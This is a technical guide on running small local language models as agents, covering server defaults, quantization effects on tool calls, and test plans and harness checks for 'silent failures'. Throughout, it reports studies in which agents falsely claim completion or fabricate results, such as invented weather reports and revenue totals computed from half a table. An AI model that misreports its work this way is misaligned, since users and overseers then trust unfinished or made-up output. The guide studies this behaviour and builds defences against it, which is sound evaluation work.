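Ollama's replies include a field called "done_reason", which normally contains "stop" if the model ended the message itself and "length" if it hit a limit. Another field, "done", shows only that the server has finished sending. A harness that checks only "done" will treat the list of 31 as complete.

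Models that reason before answering are more likely to run out of tokens, because their reasoning and answer share the same limit. A model can use all its tokens on reasoning and return an empty answer. llama.cpp has a separate limit for reasoning, which was off by default in August 2026. When a model reaches that limit, llama.cpp can insert a message telling it so, but only if the user supplies the wording. Without that message, the model goes straight from its shortened reasoning to its answer.

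### Answers and tool calls in the wrong place

The model produces a single stream of text, which the server can split into reasoning, answer and tool calls. Ollama returns each in its own field. llama.cpp can do much the same, but it can also leave the reasoning in the main text, or turn off splitting and leave everything there, including tool calls.

A harness can misread the model's output if it expects the parts in different fields. If the answer ends up in the reasoning field, a harness that reads only the main text finds an empty reply. If a tool call is left in the main text, a simple harness treats it as a closing message and ends the run. The bookkeeper would see a job that seemed to have stopped normally at invoice 12. Gurram's harness failed similarly when it accepted a final answer and never ran the tool call written beside it.

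theorydelta describes a more serious fault, in which Ollama, when streaming, returned an empty message with a normal stop signal in place of the tool call. The evidence is one report from a system in use, and the same post got the default window wrong. It is worth testing for on one's own machine, with streaming on and then off, but it doesn't show that Ollama loses tool calls in general.

Sometimes the model makes a good decision but the parser rejects it because of a small formatting mistake. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, found this consistently in a 7-billion-parameter Polish model working with a simulated weather service. The model called the first two tools correctly, but when a task needed a third, it wrote the tool's name in the field where "call_tool" belonged, and the parser rejected the call. It failed all six English-language tasks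 that needed three tools. When a small program rewrote the faulty calls, the model passed five of the six, though three of the tasks had the same wording as the other three.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports this on a larger scale in Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. The model tried to run its code on 42% of problems but made a valid call on only 8.7%. Anyone who counted only the calls that ran would conclude that it rarely tried to test its work.

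### What rounding does to the parameters

Quantization to 4 bits shrinks a 9-billion-parameter model from 18 gigabytes to about 4.5, plus some overhead. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

A common method splits the parameters into small blocks. For each block the file stores one step size, and for each parameter a small whole number that says how many steps it is from zero. Here is a block of four parameters, with the step size chosen so that the largest stays exact:

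| Original | 4 bits (step 0.10) | 3 bits (step 0.23) | 2 bits (step 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding to 4 bits changes each of the four parameters by at most 0.04, but rounding to 2 bits turns three of them into zero. One unusually large parameter can do similar damage at 4 bits. If the first parameter were 2.80, the step between representable values would have to be 0.40, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. Real formats use larger blocks and more sophisticated rounding methods, but they face the same trade-off between range and precision.

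Many users run a 4-bit model without having chosen one. As of August 2026, llama.cpp downloads a 4-bit version called Q4_K_M if the user names only the model. If that version doesn't exist, it downloads the first file in the collection, whatever its precision.

The server can also round the values in its cache, which holds working values for every token in the window. According to Ollama's FAQ, the loss of precision is very small with an 8-bit cache and small to medium with a 4-bit cache, where it may be more noticeable in long contexts. Users are most tempted to choose the smaller cache on long tasks, because that is when they run short of memory. The setting applies to every model that Ollama runs.

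### The same score with twice the errors

On most benchmarks, 4-bit models score nearly as well as the originals. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (July 2026), Jang, Yang and colleagues tested whether this holds for agents. They ran six models on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and four of the six also on its retail tasks, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each of the ten combinations of model and task set had 114 tasks, with four attempts per task. Five of the models have 26 to 35 billion parameters, and the sixth, Qwen-3.5-9B, is the only small one.

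The final scores hardly changed between 16 and 4 bits, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the ten combinations. On the telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits.

That model's individual tool calls looked much worse. The share of calls to tools it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. Nearly all of these calls were to real tools that belonged to the simulated customer, such as the switch for airplane mode on the customer's phone. The model was confusing its role with the customer's, and it had done so before quantization. Of its 1,646 mistaken calls at 4 bits, only three named a tool that it had never wrongly called at 16 bits.

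Jang and colleagues attribute this to decisions in which the model scores two tools almost equally. Suppose the model gives the right tool a score of 5.0 and the wrong one 2.0. Rounding errors that shift the scores by 0.2 don't change which tool it picks. If the scores are 5.0 and 4.9, the same shift can put the wrong tool first. Quantization would then mostly make the model's occasional mistakes more frequent. The list of mistaken calls fits this explanation, but the researchers had not recorded the scores, so the evidence for it is indirect.

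The final score stayed flat because the benchmark lets the agent retry after a failed call. A call to a missing tool returns an error message, and the agent can continue until it has made ten failed calls. Gemma averaged 1.45 failed calls per conversation at 16 bits and 3.64 at 4 bits, so most conversations stayed well below the limit. In conversations with at least one failed call, Gemma still succeeded 55% of the time at either precision.

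Jang and colleagues then recalculated the scores from the same logs, counting an attempt as successful only if it had stayed within a lower limit on failed calls. The 4-bit model was 1.3 points behind with ten failed calls allowed, 7.5 points behind with five, and 16.7 points behind with two. These are projections, because nobody reran the tasks with the stricter limits, and a model might behave differently under them. But many real tools allow fewer retries than the benchmark does, and an agent that pays a supplier or deletes a file can't always try again.

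Quantization left most of the models undamaged. Error rates rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations, and in the second, Qwen-3.5-27B on the telecom tasks, they rose from 0.3% to just 1.2%. The 9-billion-parameter model was unaffected, with mistaken calls at 0.6% before and 0.4% after. At 8 bits, no model got significantly worse.

Neither the size nor the type of model predicted the damage. A high error rate at 16 bits was an unreliable warning sign. Another Gemma model, with 26 billion parameters, started from almost the same rate as the 31-billion one (19.3%) but rose only to 23.1%, an increase that could be chance. The errors were also easy to reduce. When the harness responded to each failed call by asking for a correction and listing the available tools again, the 31-billion model's mistaken calls at 4 bits fell from 1,646 to 82, and its score rose to 71.3%.

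### Collapse at 2 bits

Prejzner's September 2026 experiments cover smaller models and coarser rounding. He tested three models that can work in Polish on 67 tasks with the weather service, most of them chains in which each tool call depends on an earlier result. The models were Bielik-11B, which is slightly above the usual size limit for a small model; Bielik-Minitron-7B, a cut-down version of it; and Llama-PLLuM-8B, from a different family.

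| Tasks passed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models' scores collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. Above 3 bits, the scores vary without a clear trend. The 11-billion-parameter model's dip at 4 bits was not statistically significant once Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. Each score comes from a single run, and some of the grading was too strict about format.

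The models failed in very different ways. At 2 bits, Bielik-11B failed 64 tasks, and in 37 of them it gave a neatly formatted final answer at the first step without calling any tool. In 36 of those answers, it stated a temperature, gave a forecast or claimed to have sent an alert. Its instructions included an example sentence about rain and 7.5 degrees in Kraków, and 18 of the 37 answers were modeled on it, most of them keeping the 7.5 degrees. A user who had asked about another city would have received a plausible but invented report.

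At 3 bits, 27 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 36 failures used up all the allowed steps, which a harness can easily report. At 2 bits, only 19 of its 57 failures did so, and the other 38 ended with a final answer. The extra rounding made this model fail more often and made its failures harder to detect. PLLuM performed poorly at every precision, mostly producing wrong values and wrong sequences of calls, so quantization was not its main problem.

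These results fit the table of rounded parameters, where the large losses came at 2 bits. They are also a good reason to prefer a smaller model at 4 bits to a larger one at 2 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits passed half of the tasks. The 11-billion-parameter model at 2 bits takes up less memory, but it passed only three of 67.

### Why 4 bits sometimes beats 8

The difference between 8-bit and 4-bit precision is small enough that other choices can reverse it. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on calculating discounts and shipping fees for customer orders. In each test, one tool call failed once but would work if the model repeated it. Hu wrote five versions of the instructions and tested each at both precisions.

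When its instructions were numbered rules, Qwen recovered from tool failures 50 percentage points less often at 8 bits than at 4, but when they were short commands, it recovered 35 points more often at 8 bits. Both comparisons used the same ten tasks, which Qwen could complete at either precision when no tool failed. Llama's results varied less, from no difference to a 20-point advantage for 8 bits. Only one version of the instructions required repeated attempts before giving up on a tool, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

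The way of counting mattered just as much. For Llama with the short commands, the same logs support three answers:

- When Hu scored each precision on the tasks it could do without a fault, 4 bits was ahead by 17.5 points.
- On the nine tasks that both could do, there was no difference.
- On all 20 tasks, with a task the model couldn't do in the first place counted as a failure, 8 bits was ahead by 28.3 points.

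The first comparison is misleading because the 8-bit model could do 19 tasks and the 4-bit model only ten, so the 8-bit model had to recover on harder tasks. The last comparison is closest to what a user would experience.

The 8-bit Llama's lead over the 4-bit version depended on the parser. Hu's harness accepted expressions such as "200.0 * 0.5" where the instructions asked for a plain number. The 8-bit version wrote its answer this way in 30 of 38 successful attempts, and the 4-bit version in 3 of 20. When Hu rescored the logs with a strict parser, the 8-bit version's 28.3-point lead became a 15-point lead for the 4-bit version. A user could see the same reversal just by switching to a stricter harness.

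In November 2026, Mehboob and colleagues tested coding agents using Devstral-Small and three Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model on 115 competition problems, three times each, at 16 bits and rounded to 4 bits by two methods. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy when rounded. But the models solved at most 14% of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest loss.

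The 7-billion-parameter model reached its answers differently after rounding. At 16 bits, it solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it. With one of the 4-bit methods, it solved none without running its code and 25 after running it. The total fell only from 27 to 25, but the 4-bit model seems to depend on being able to test its work. A user who ran it without a way to run code might see a much larger loss.

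Devstral's failures were harder to notice at 4 bits than at 16. At 16 bits, about 53 of the 115 programs crashed and 45 ran but gave a wrong answer. At 4 bits, 37 to 39 crashed and 51 or 52 ran but gave a wrong answer. More programs also ran out of time. A score that counts all of these simply as failures would not show the change.

### What to log and check

Because defaults differ between versions and machines, a user should record the settings in force during the job, not those in the manual. The most useful ones are these:

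| Setting | What to record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Name, version and date | Whether an update has changed a default |
| Model file | Exact file name, bits per parameter, precision of the cache | That the server did not pick another version |
| Template | The finished text of one request | That the instruction and every tool description are in it |
| Context window | Tokens available to each request | The "context" column of the command `ollama ps`, or the window per slot in llama.cpp's log |
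| Prompt length | Tokens processed in each request | That the number keeps rising as the conversation grows |
| Overflow | The "truncate" and "shift" settings in Ollama | That a prompt that is too long causes an error |
| Reply | Length limit, reasoning limit and reason for stopping | That no reply ended because of its length |
| Parser | The raw output, before sorting | That no tool call or answer was left in another field |
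| Randomness | Temperature and seed | That a repeated run uses the same values |

Users can easily miss the warning sign in a prompt's reported length. One user of an old Ollama version reported a bug because the server counted 1,026 tokens for each of three very long prompts of different lengths. Another user suggested that the prompts had overflowed the context window and the server was counting only what was left.

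The quickest check is to overflow the window deliberately before starting the real job, by sending one prompt that is longer than the window and has an instruction in its first line. If the server returns an error, it will probably also return one at invoice seven. If it returns a fluent reply that ignores the first line, the user needs a larger window or a shorter job.

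## How can a test expose silent failures?

Correct settings don't tell a user how often a model will present bad work as finished. To measure that, a tester needs jobs with known right answers and a way of grading them that ignores the model's own account. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, write down what the finished files should contain, and keep this from the model.
2. Start every run from a fresh copy of the files.
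3. When the run ends, have a program compare the files with the expected result, without reading the model's closing message.
4. In a separate field, record whether the message claimed completion, admitted a failure or did neither. Note also if the run crashed or hit a limit.
5. Count the combinations in a table of claims against outcomes, like the one for the 100 invoice jobs, and calculate the three rates from it.

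The comparison should include files the job was not meant to change, because the small models in *WorldBench* often damaged one of them while getting the requested file right.

The tester also needs a fixed rule for what counts as a claim of completion. Rodrigues and colleagues counted one only if the word "DONE" began a line of its own outside any program code, so "this is NOT DONE" did not count. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) defines false success more narrowly, requiring that the agent saw some sign that its work was right, such as a passing check, before it declared the task done. That rule leaves out an agent that claimed completion without checking anything, a case that a test for silent failures should count.

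A required status line makes claims easy to record, but it can also change them. Zhu and colleagues tested an evidence contract that included such a line, and the contract nearly eliminated false reports. The test should therefore use the same wording as the real job when it asks for the closing message.

Using few categories helps graders classify runs consistently. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), two language models sorted 216 agent runs. They agreed on 67% of runs when the categories described behavior, such as "retry loop" or "drift", and on 94% when they only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, made up or missing.

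### Jobs that cannot be done

A test of short, ordinary jobs may contain too few failures to show how the model reports them. One way to produce more failures is to run the same job with 5, 10, 20 and 40 documents.

Impossible tasks make a quicker test, because any claim to have completed one is false. It is hard to make sure that a task is impossible, since an agent that loses one tool may find another way to do it. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three large models do existing benchmark tasks, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. Two people then checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those they checked were impossible.

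Before starting each task, the models had to decide whether it was feasible and stop if it was not. Qwen3.5-9B, the only small model in the main comparison, went ahead on 73.9% of the impossible tasks, compared with 23.5% for GPT-5.5. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because within the Llama 3.1 family the 405-billion-parameter model did worse than the 70-billion-parameter one. The study did not measure whether models that went ahead claimed success at the end.

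Cheng and colleagues read 100 of the runs that went ahead, and in 91 of them the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorized answers from public benchmarks. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because they list 678 impossible tasks as completed correctly by Qwen3.5-9B, which is exactly the number it went ahead on. It is therefore unclear how many of the answers were right. Either way, testers can avoid memorized answers by using private or newly written documents.

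### Planted faults

A tester can plant a fault at a chosen point, such as a missing file, an out-of-date record or a tool that returns half its data. Kaynar and colleagues planted nine kinds of fault in 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. Four models made 2,100 runs with a fault. Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model, gave a correct answer in 19% of its runs and a made-up one in 26%. In the other 55%, it reported a problem or gave no result.

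Across all four models, agents made up an answer in 38% of runs when a tool returned incomplete data, compared with 15% when access was refused. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The sum was correct for the rows it had, and no error message indicated that any were missing.

The researchers planted faults at the same point and changed only what the tool returned, to isolate the effect of the content. When the data was incomplete, models made up answers in 35% of runs and explicitly refused in 16%. Llama-3.1-8B made up answers in 37% and refused in 33%. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, which had only one step and a visible error, the same model falsely reported success just 6% of the time. A small model that handles isolated error messages well may therefore do worse on longer tasks, and a test needs both visible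 errors and incomplete data.

Testers also have to check that the fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In another 84 runs, the data that was supposed to be incomplete was unchanged, for example because the table had only one row. Counting these runs as if the fault had occurred underestimates how often a model fails silently.

Even a fault that takes effect may leave nothing for the model to notice. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, reveal it only after the error has caused harm, or never reveal it. If an address list is out of date and no other document contradicts it, a wrong address doesn't show whether the model was paying attention. Each planted fault should come with a clue that a careful reader would notice, such as a folder tool that returns 10 names but gives the total as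 20.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) suggests other faults to plant, such as a tool that reports success without changing anything. This fault suits tests of any task that involves saving or moving files.

### The same jobs with nothing wrong

Each faulty job needs a matching job in which everything works. Otherwise, a model that ends every job with "some documents may be missing" would pass by flagging every incomplete listing, even though its warning is useless for telling incomplete listings from complete ones.

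In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 tasks with planted faults. They treated an explicit error as a problem 91% of the time and a plausible but wrong value as one 59% of the time. But they also reported a problem 27% of the time when the tool had worked correctly, so the 59% on its own would overstate how well they spotted wrong values.

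Kraishan also ran the working tasks twice with the same model, and the two runs left the files and records in the same state only 63% of the time. After a planted timeout, 60% of runs matched a fault-free run, so the timeout had done little measurable harm. A tester who used one fault-free run as the answer key would have blamed the timeout for the mismatches in the other 40%. For office work, writing the expected result by hand is safer.

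### Problems that nobody mentions

Real documents contain problems that the instructions don't mention, such as amounts in two currencies. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman built a test for these problems. One task uses a file of the companies in the S&P 500 share index, with all the companies for a given date in a single cell. An agent that reads only the first company in each cell produces a normal-looking table that tracks one share instead of the whole index.

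The test has ten families of data tasks. Each family has one version whose instructions give no hint and others whose instructions point to a particular problem. A program scores the data and the warnings separately, which distinguishes a model that gets the numbers right but doesn't report missing records from one that does report them. A model that handles a problem only when the instructions mention it has the skill but doesn't check for the problem unprompted.

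Claude Haiku 4.5 raised 74% of the relevant warnings in an ordinary agent loop, and 90% when the harness added a planning step before the work and a check after it. On the versions without hints, the added steps increased the figure from 57% to 74%. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure depends largely on whether the loop includes a prompt about problems.

That conclusion is less certain for small models. Two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, gained nothing from the new loop, because one stopped early and the other filled its context window. Haiku also improved partly because the new harness accepted answers wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. The ordinary harness had rejected 22 of 147 submissions only because of this formatting. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute nearly half of the rise in the overall score to this change, but they could not work out how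 much it contributed to the rise in warnings. The program also found warnings by searching for keywords, so it could miss one that was worded unusually.

### One agent, four tasks

The result of a test can depend on which tasks it uses. One developer ran a browser agent on four web tasks with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, neither of which is small by the usual limit. After each run, a program checked whether the page met a condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent.

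| Silent failures | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Counting elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Deleting down to one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Testing only the login task would have revealed no silent failures in 40 runs, and testing only the deletion task would have ranked gpt-oss-120b far ahead, although it was no better at counting. The agent never admitted a failure in any of the 160 runs. But when the developer logged the agent out halfway through the login task, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. This fits the pattern in planted faults, since a login page that reappears is easy to notice.

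The developer had earlier drawn a much broader conclusion from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which often logged in correctly, then clicked "Logout" and reported success. The developer claimed this was a general property of browser agents, then built two new tasks to reproduce it, found no silent failures in ten runs, and withdrew the claim. Even on the original task, the rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions, with 34 silent failures in 89 runs overall. In three early sessions, the rate had looked steady at about 55%.

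At one point, the test program also accidentally described the planted fault in the agent's instructions, and three versions of the test then showed no silent failures. Reading the full text the model receives would catch this kind of leak. Later, the company hosting Llama-3.3-70B withdrew it, which ended that part of the work. People who test a local model can keep the model file and repeat the test.

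### How many runs are enough

If a model fails silently with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no silent failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a silent failure | True rate could still be (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
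| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest tests. The browser agent had no silent failures in 20 logins, so it could still fail silently in one login in seven. Small samples can still show large differences. For the deletion task, the 95% range is about 36% to 81% for Mistral Small and 1% to 32% for gpt-oss-120b, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

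These figures describe one task. To learn about a whole job with varied documents, the tester needs more tasks, because repeats of one task mostly give the same result. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and solved ten every time, so only 35 gave mixed results.

A standard formula shows how much the repeats are worth. If a tester runs each of m tasks k times, and the results for the same task have a correlation of r, the runs are worth about as much as

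mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

runs on separate tasks. In the coding experiment, differences within tasks accounted for only 34% of the variation, which puts r at about 0.66. With that value, 20 runs of each of 15 tasks are worth 300 / 13.5, or about 22 separate tasks. A clean record would then rule out only rates above roughly 13%, whereas 300 different tasks would rule out rates above 1%. The correlation for silent failures may differ from the one for success, so this is only a rough guide.

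A few repeats are still useful, because a single run can go badly wrong. Prejzner ran the 8-bit Bielik-11B three times on his 67 tasks, with some randomness in token choice. It passed 49 tasks in one run, 48 in another and only 8 in the remaining one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which covers programming tests, recommends a pilot with two or three repeats to see how much results vary.

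It also recommends calculating the margin of error by task. The tester draws tasks at random from the test, allowing the same task to come up more than once, and keeps all the runs of each task together. Repeating this thousands of times and recalculating the rate each time gives a range. García-Carrasco and colleagues likewise treated the task as the unit, and compared models on the same tasks so that none had an easier set. The method fails when the test contains no silent failures, because the rate is then zero every time. In that case, the formula for a clean record applies, with n as the number of tasks.

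### When the grader is wrong

Stricter checks can expose silent failures that a lenient grader passes. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the checks on their mechanical parts and regraded 519 attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. The new checks exposed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection. One plate had passed although its holes went only 5 millimeters into 8 millimeters of material, because the original check covered each hole's position and width but not its depth.

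The grader was also too strict in places. Leaving aside the ambiguous bracket, the engineer who reviewed the parts disagreed with the grader on 4 of 62 parts, passing all 4 after the grader had failed them. Three of those had counted as silent failures. The exact tolerances mattered less, and halving them all changed no verdict in the main experiment because most of the bad parts had large errors, such as a missing recess.

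Prejzner found three ways in which his own grader failed correct work by Polish models of 7 to 11 billion parameters:

- **Rounding:** Some right answers were averages such as 7.76, and a model that had rounded an earlier step to one decimal place got a slightly different number. This affected 14 of 96 failures in arithmetic.
- **Answer type:** The grader accepted the answer 46.4 as text but rejected it as a number. On one set of ten tasks, the 8-bit Bielik-11B passed two under the original rule and nine when Prejzner forgave this.
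- **An unstated rule:** In some tasks the grader failed any model that used a tool, but the instructions never said that tools were forbidden. Bielik-11B gave exactly the right number in four of ten such tasks and failed all four.

The rounding problem had changed the main conclusion. In the first results, performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner chose numbers that rounding could not affect, the collapse appeared between 3 and 2 bits instead. A user who had trusted the first version would have rejected 3-bit models for the wrong reason.

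By contrast, when Prejzner added the unstated rule to the instructions, Bielik-11B stopped using tools but still passed only one of the ten tasks. It now failed mostly because it averaged the wrong readings.

A task that every model fails may itself be faulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 such tasks and confirmed only 78 as working tasks that no agent had solved. The other 47 needed repair, removal or more evidence.

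The best protection is to test the grader before testing the model. Prejzner gave his corrected grader an exact solution, a solution with a rounded intermediate step, and a solution with a wrong value, and confirmed that it passed the first two and failed the last. After the real runs, a person should read a sample of both passes and failures without knowing the grader's verdicts.

### A test plan for a filing assistant

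Suppose a user wants a 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop to file scanned letters. For each letter, the model has to move the file to the sender's folder, put the date in its name and add a line to an index. A normal batch is 20 letters. The plan has 140 jobs:

| Group | Jobs | What the tester changes | Right ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 | Ten sets of letters, each cut to 5, 10, 20 and 40 | All letters filed, completion claimed |
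| Missing file | 10 | The batch list names a letter that is not there | The rest filed, the missing letter named |
| Stale record | 10 | The address list has a sender's old name, the letter has the new one | New name used or conflict reported |
| Half a listing | 10 | The folder tool returns 10 names and a total of 20 | Other letters found or gap reported |
| Unstated problem | 10 | Some letters put the day first in dates, others the month | Dates right, unclear ones flagged |
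| Impossible | 10 | No tool can move or copy a file | Model says that it can't file the letters |
| Working twins | 50 | The 50 jobs above with the fault removed | All letters filed, no needless warning |

The grader lists every file before and after the run. It checks that each letter exists exactly once, with its contents unchanged, in the right folder and under the right name, and that the index has one correct line for it. For the faulty jobs, it also needs a list of the letters the model could not have filed. Before using the grader, the tester tries it on four folders prepared by hand: a perfect one, an untouched one, one with a wrong date, and one whose index is correct but in a different order.

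A test should run the model with the same settings as in daily use, including any written reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning from their agents, the share of correct answers stayed the same but made-up answers rose from 17% to 26%.

Running 20 of the jobs three times in a pilot adds 40 runs. At ten minutes each, the 180 runs take 30 hours, so a laptop can finish them over a weekend. If the repeats mostly agree, any further time is better spent on new letters.

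The plan includes 60 different working batches of 20 letters, counting the twins and ten from the length group. If none of them ends in a silent failure, the true rate for normal batches could still be about 5%. If none of the ten faulty jobs in a group does, the true rate for such jobs could still be 26%, so these groups can reveal a serious weakness but can't rule one out. The twins show whether the model's warnings distinguish faulty jobs from working ones. If it warns of missing letters in all ten half-listing jobs and in eight of their ten twins, the user will soon learn to ignore the warning.

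The groups should not go into one overall rate. More than a third of these jobs contain a fault, which is probably far more than in the user's real post. The report should give:

- the exact model file, program version and settings
- the table of claims against outcomes for each group, in counts as well as percentages
- the number of different jobs, the runs per job and a margin of error calculated by job
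- how many planted faults took effect, and what clue the model could have seen
- how many runs crashed, hit a limit or lost output in the parser
- every correction to the grader, with the results before and after it

The user should keep the letters and the grader, and run at least the working batches again after each update to the server program.

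## Which checks stop a false claim before it reaches the user?

In a simple harness, the model decides when the task is done. A developer can have the harness decide instead. The harness then treats the model's closing message as a request to finish, checks the files, and either ends the run or sends the model a list of problems to fix.

In the batch of 100 invoice jobs, the model claimed completion 80 times, and 25 of those claims were false. Suppose the checks stop 20 of the 25 false claims but also hold back five of the 55 true ones because one check is too strict. The user then sees 55 claims, 50 of them true. Claim precision rises from 69% to 91%, and the silent-failure rate falls from 25% to 5%, but someone has to review five correct spreadsheets unnecessarily.

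### Measure first, then claim

The clearest test of such a rule comes from the mechanical parts of Rodrigues and colleagues. They gave four models 13 design tasks, from a plain washer to a bracket with holes in two directions. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 156 attempts per set-up:

- **Single attempt:** The model writes the code once and gets no feedback.
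- **Measured:** The harness runs the code and returns the part's dimensions, volume, center of mass and the position of every round hole. The model can then revise its code. If it claims completion in the same message as new code, the harness rejects the claim until the model has seen the measurements of that code.
- **Separate checker:** The same model plays a planner, a coder and a checker. The checker compares the measurements with the specification and either passes the part or sends it back.

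The measurements never included the target values or a pass-or-fail result. A model given "hole length 15 mm" still had to compare that figure with the 30 mm in the specification to detect the error.

| | Single attempt | Measured | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Attempts with a completion claim | 98% | 81% | 57% |
| Claim precision | 64% | 96% | 96% |
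| Correct parts | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| Tokens read per attempt | 211 | 2,821 | 2,279 |
| Tokens written per attempt | 735 | 1,549 | 2,787 |

The measured set-up removed most of the silent failures and produced more correct parts. It read about 13 times as much text as a single attempt and wrote about twice as much. On a laptop, the extra text takes time to process and uses up part of the context window.

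The rates by model rest on 39 attempts each, so one part makes a difference of 2.6 points:

| Silent failures (correct parts) | Single attempt | Measured | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% (46%) | 3% (62%) | 0% (41%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18% (36%) | 5% (54%) | 0% (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% (90%) | 0% (100%) | 3% (95%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 8% (85%) | 5% (95%) | 8% (72%) |

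The two weaker models improved most, which is encouraging for small models. But none of the four is a small local model, and a 9-billion-parameter model might use the same measurements much less effectively.

In one of the five remaining failures, DeepSeek designed a sleeve whose hole should have run through all 30 mm but stopped at 15 mm. The harness reported the 15 mm measurement. In its final message, the model noted that the hole was half the required length but still claimed completion. The rule had made the model check the measurement, but nothing made it act on the result. A harness that compared the measured and required lengths itself would have rejected the claim. Three of the other four failures came from the bracket task with the ambiguous description. Without that task, the silent-failure rate was 11.1% for single attempts and 1.4% for measured ones.

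### Was it the feedback or the rule?

The measured set-up gives the model feedback and also rejects early claims of completion. To separate the effects of the two, Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same feedback but a looser rule that let the model send new code and claim completion in one message.

The looser rule led to 14 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with five under the strict rule. This result is marginal, since a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the rules were equally good (p = 0.056). Claim precision rose from 68% under the looser rule to 96% under the strict one, a gain far too large to put down to chance. The difference in silent failures is probably less clear than the gain in precision because many false claims under the looser rule came with no valid part, so they did not count as silent.

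Under the looser rule, the models got 64% of the parts right, the same as with no feedback. The measurements were available, but a model could finish without reading the ones that mattered. So the strict rule seems to work by making sure the model gets the feedback before it makes a claim, and the rule would be useless without that feedback.

The strict rule cut silent failures from six to one for Haiku, from four to none for Sonnet and from four to two for DeepSeek, but Qwen's rose from none to two. The researchers ran the looser rule on Sonnet and Qwen three months after the strict one, and reached Sonnet through a different service, so something other than the rule may have affected those two models' results.

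The set-up with a separate checker matched the strict rule's precision by claiming success less often. Of its 60 failed attempts, 53 never produced a valid part. The coder in this set-up received the checker's remarks instead of the raw measurements, and its code crashed more often. The checker held back three wrong parts, but also 11 correct ones. A small model would probably make a worse checker, since 9-billion-parameter models judged finished work poorly in *Blind Spots*. A developer with one laptop should try the strict rule before adding more roles.

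### Refusing "done" from a small model

The nearest evidence for small models comes from *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), a Windows harness written for models of one to nine billion parameters. When the model tries to finish, Mingbird rejects the attempt if the model has done no work, the task's own tests fail, the closing summary names a file that doesn't exist, or the plan still has open items. The rejection includes the next action to take.

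These four checks were tested on a Gemma 4 model classed as 2B, using 18 tasks such as cleaning data and planning a release, with three runs per task. A program scored the finished files from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.86 with everything on, 0.76 without the four checks, and 0.71 when a reminder to update the plan was also turned off. The difference of 0.15 between the highest and lowest averages has a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.25.

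Adding a sentence to the instructions did not have the same effect. In Mingbird and three other harnesses, Wang and Huang told the model to reread the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. Mingbird's average fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.80, and none of the others measurably narrowed its gap with Mingbird. The best of them scored 0.33 without the sentence and 0.28 with it. The experiment compares whole harnesses, so it doesn't show what the sentence would do in Mingbird with the checks turned off.

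The follow-up is less favorable. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, turned off the checks for four models, once per task:

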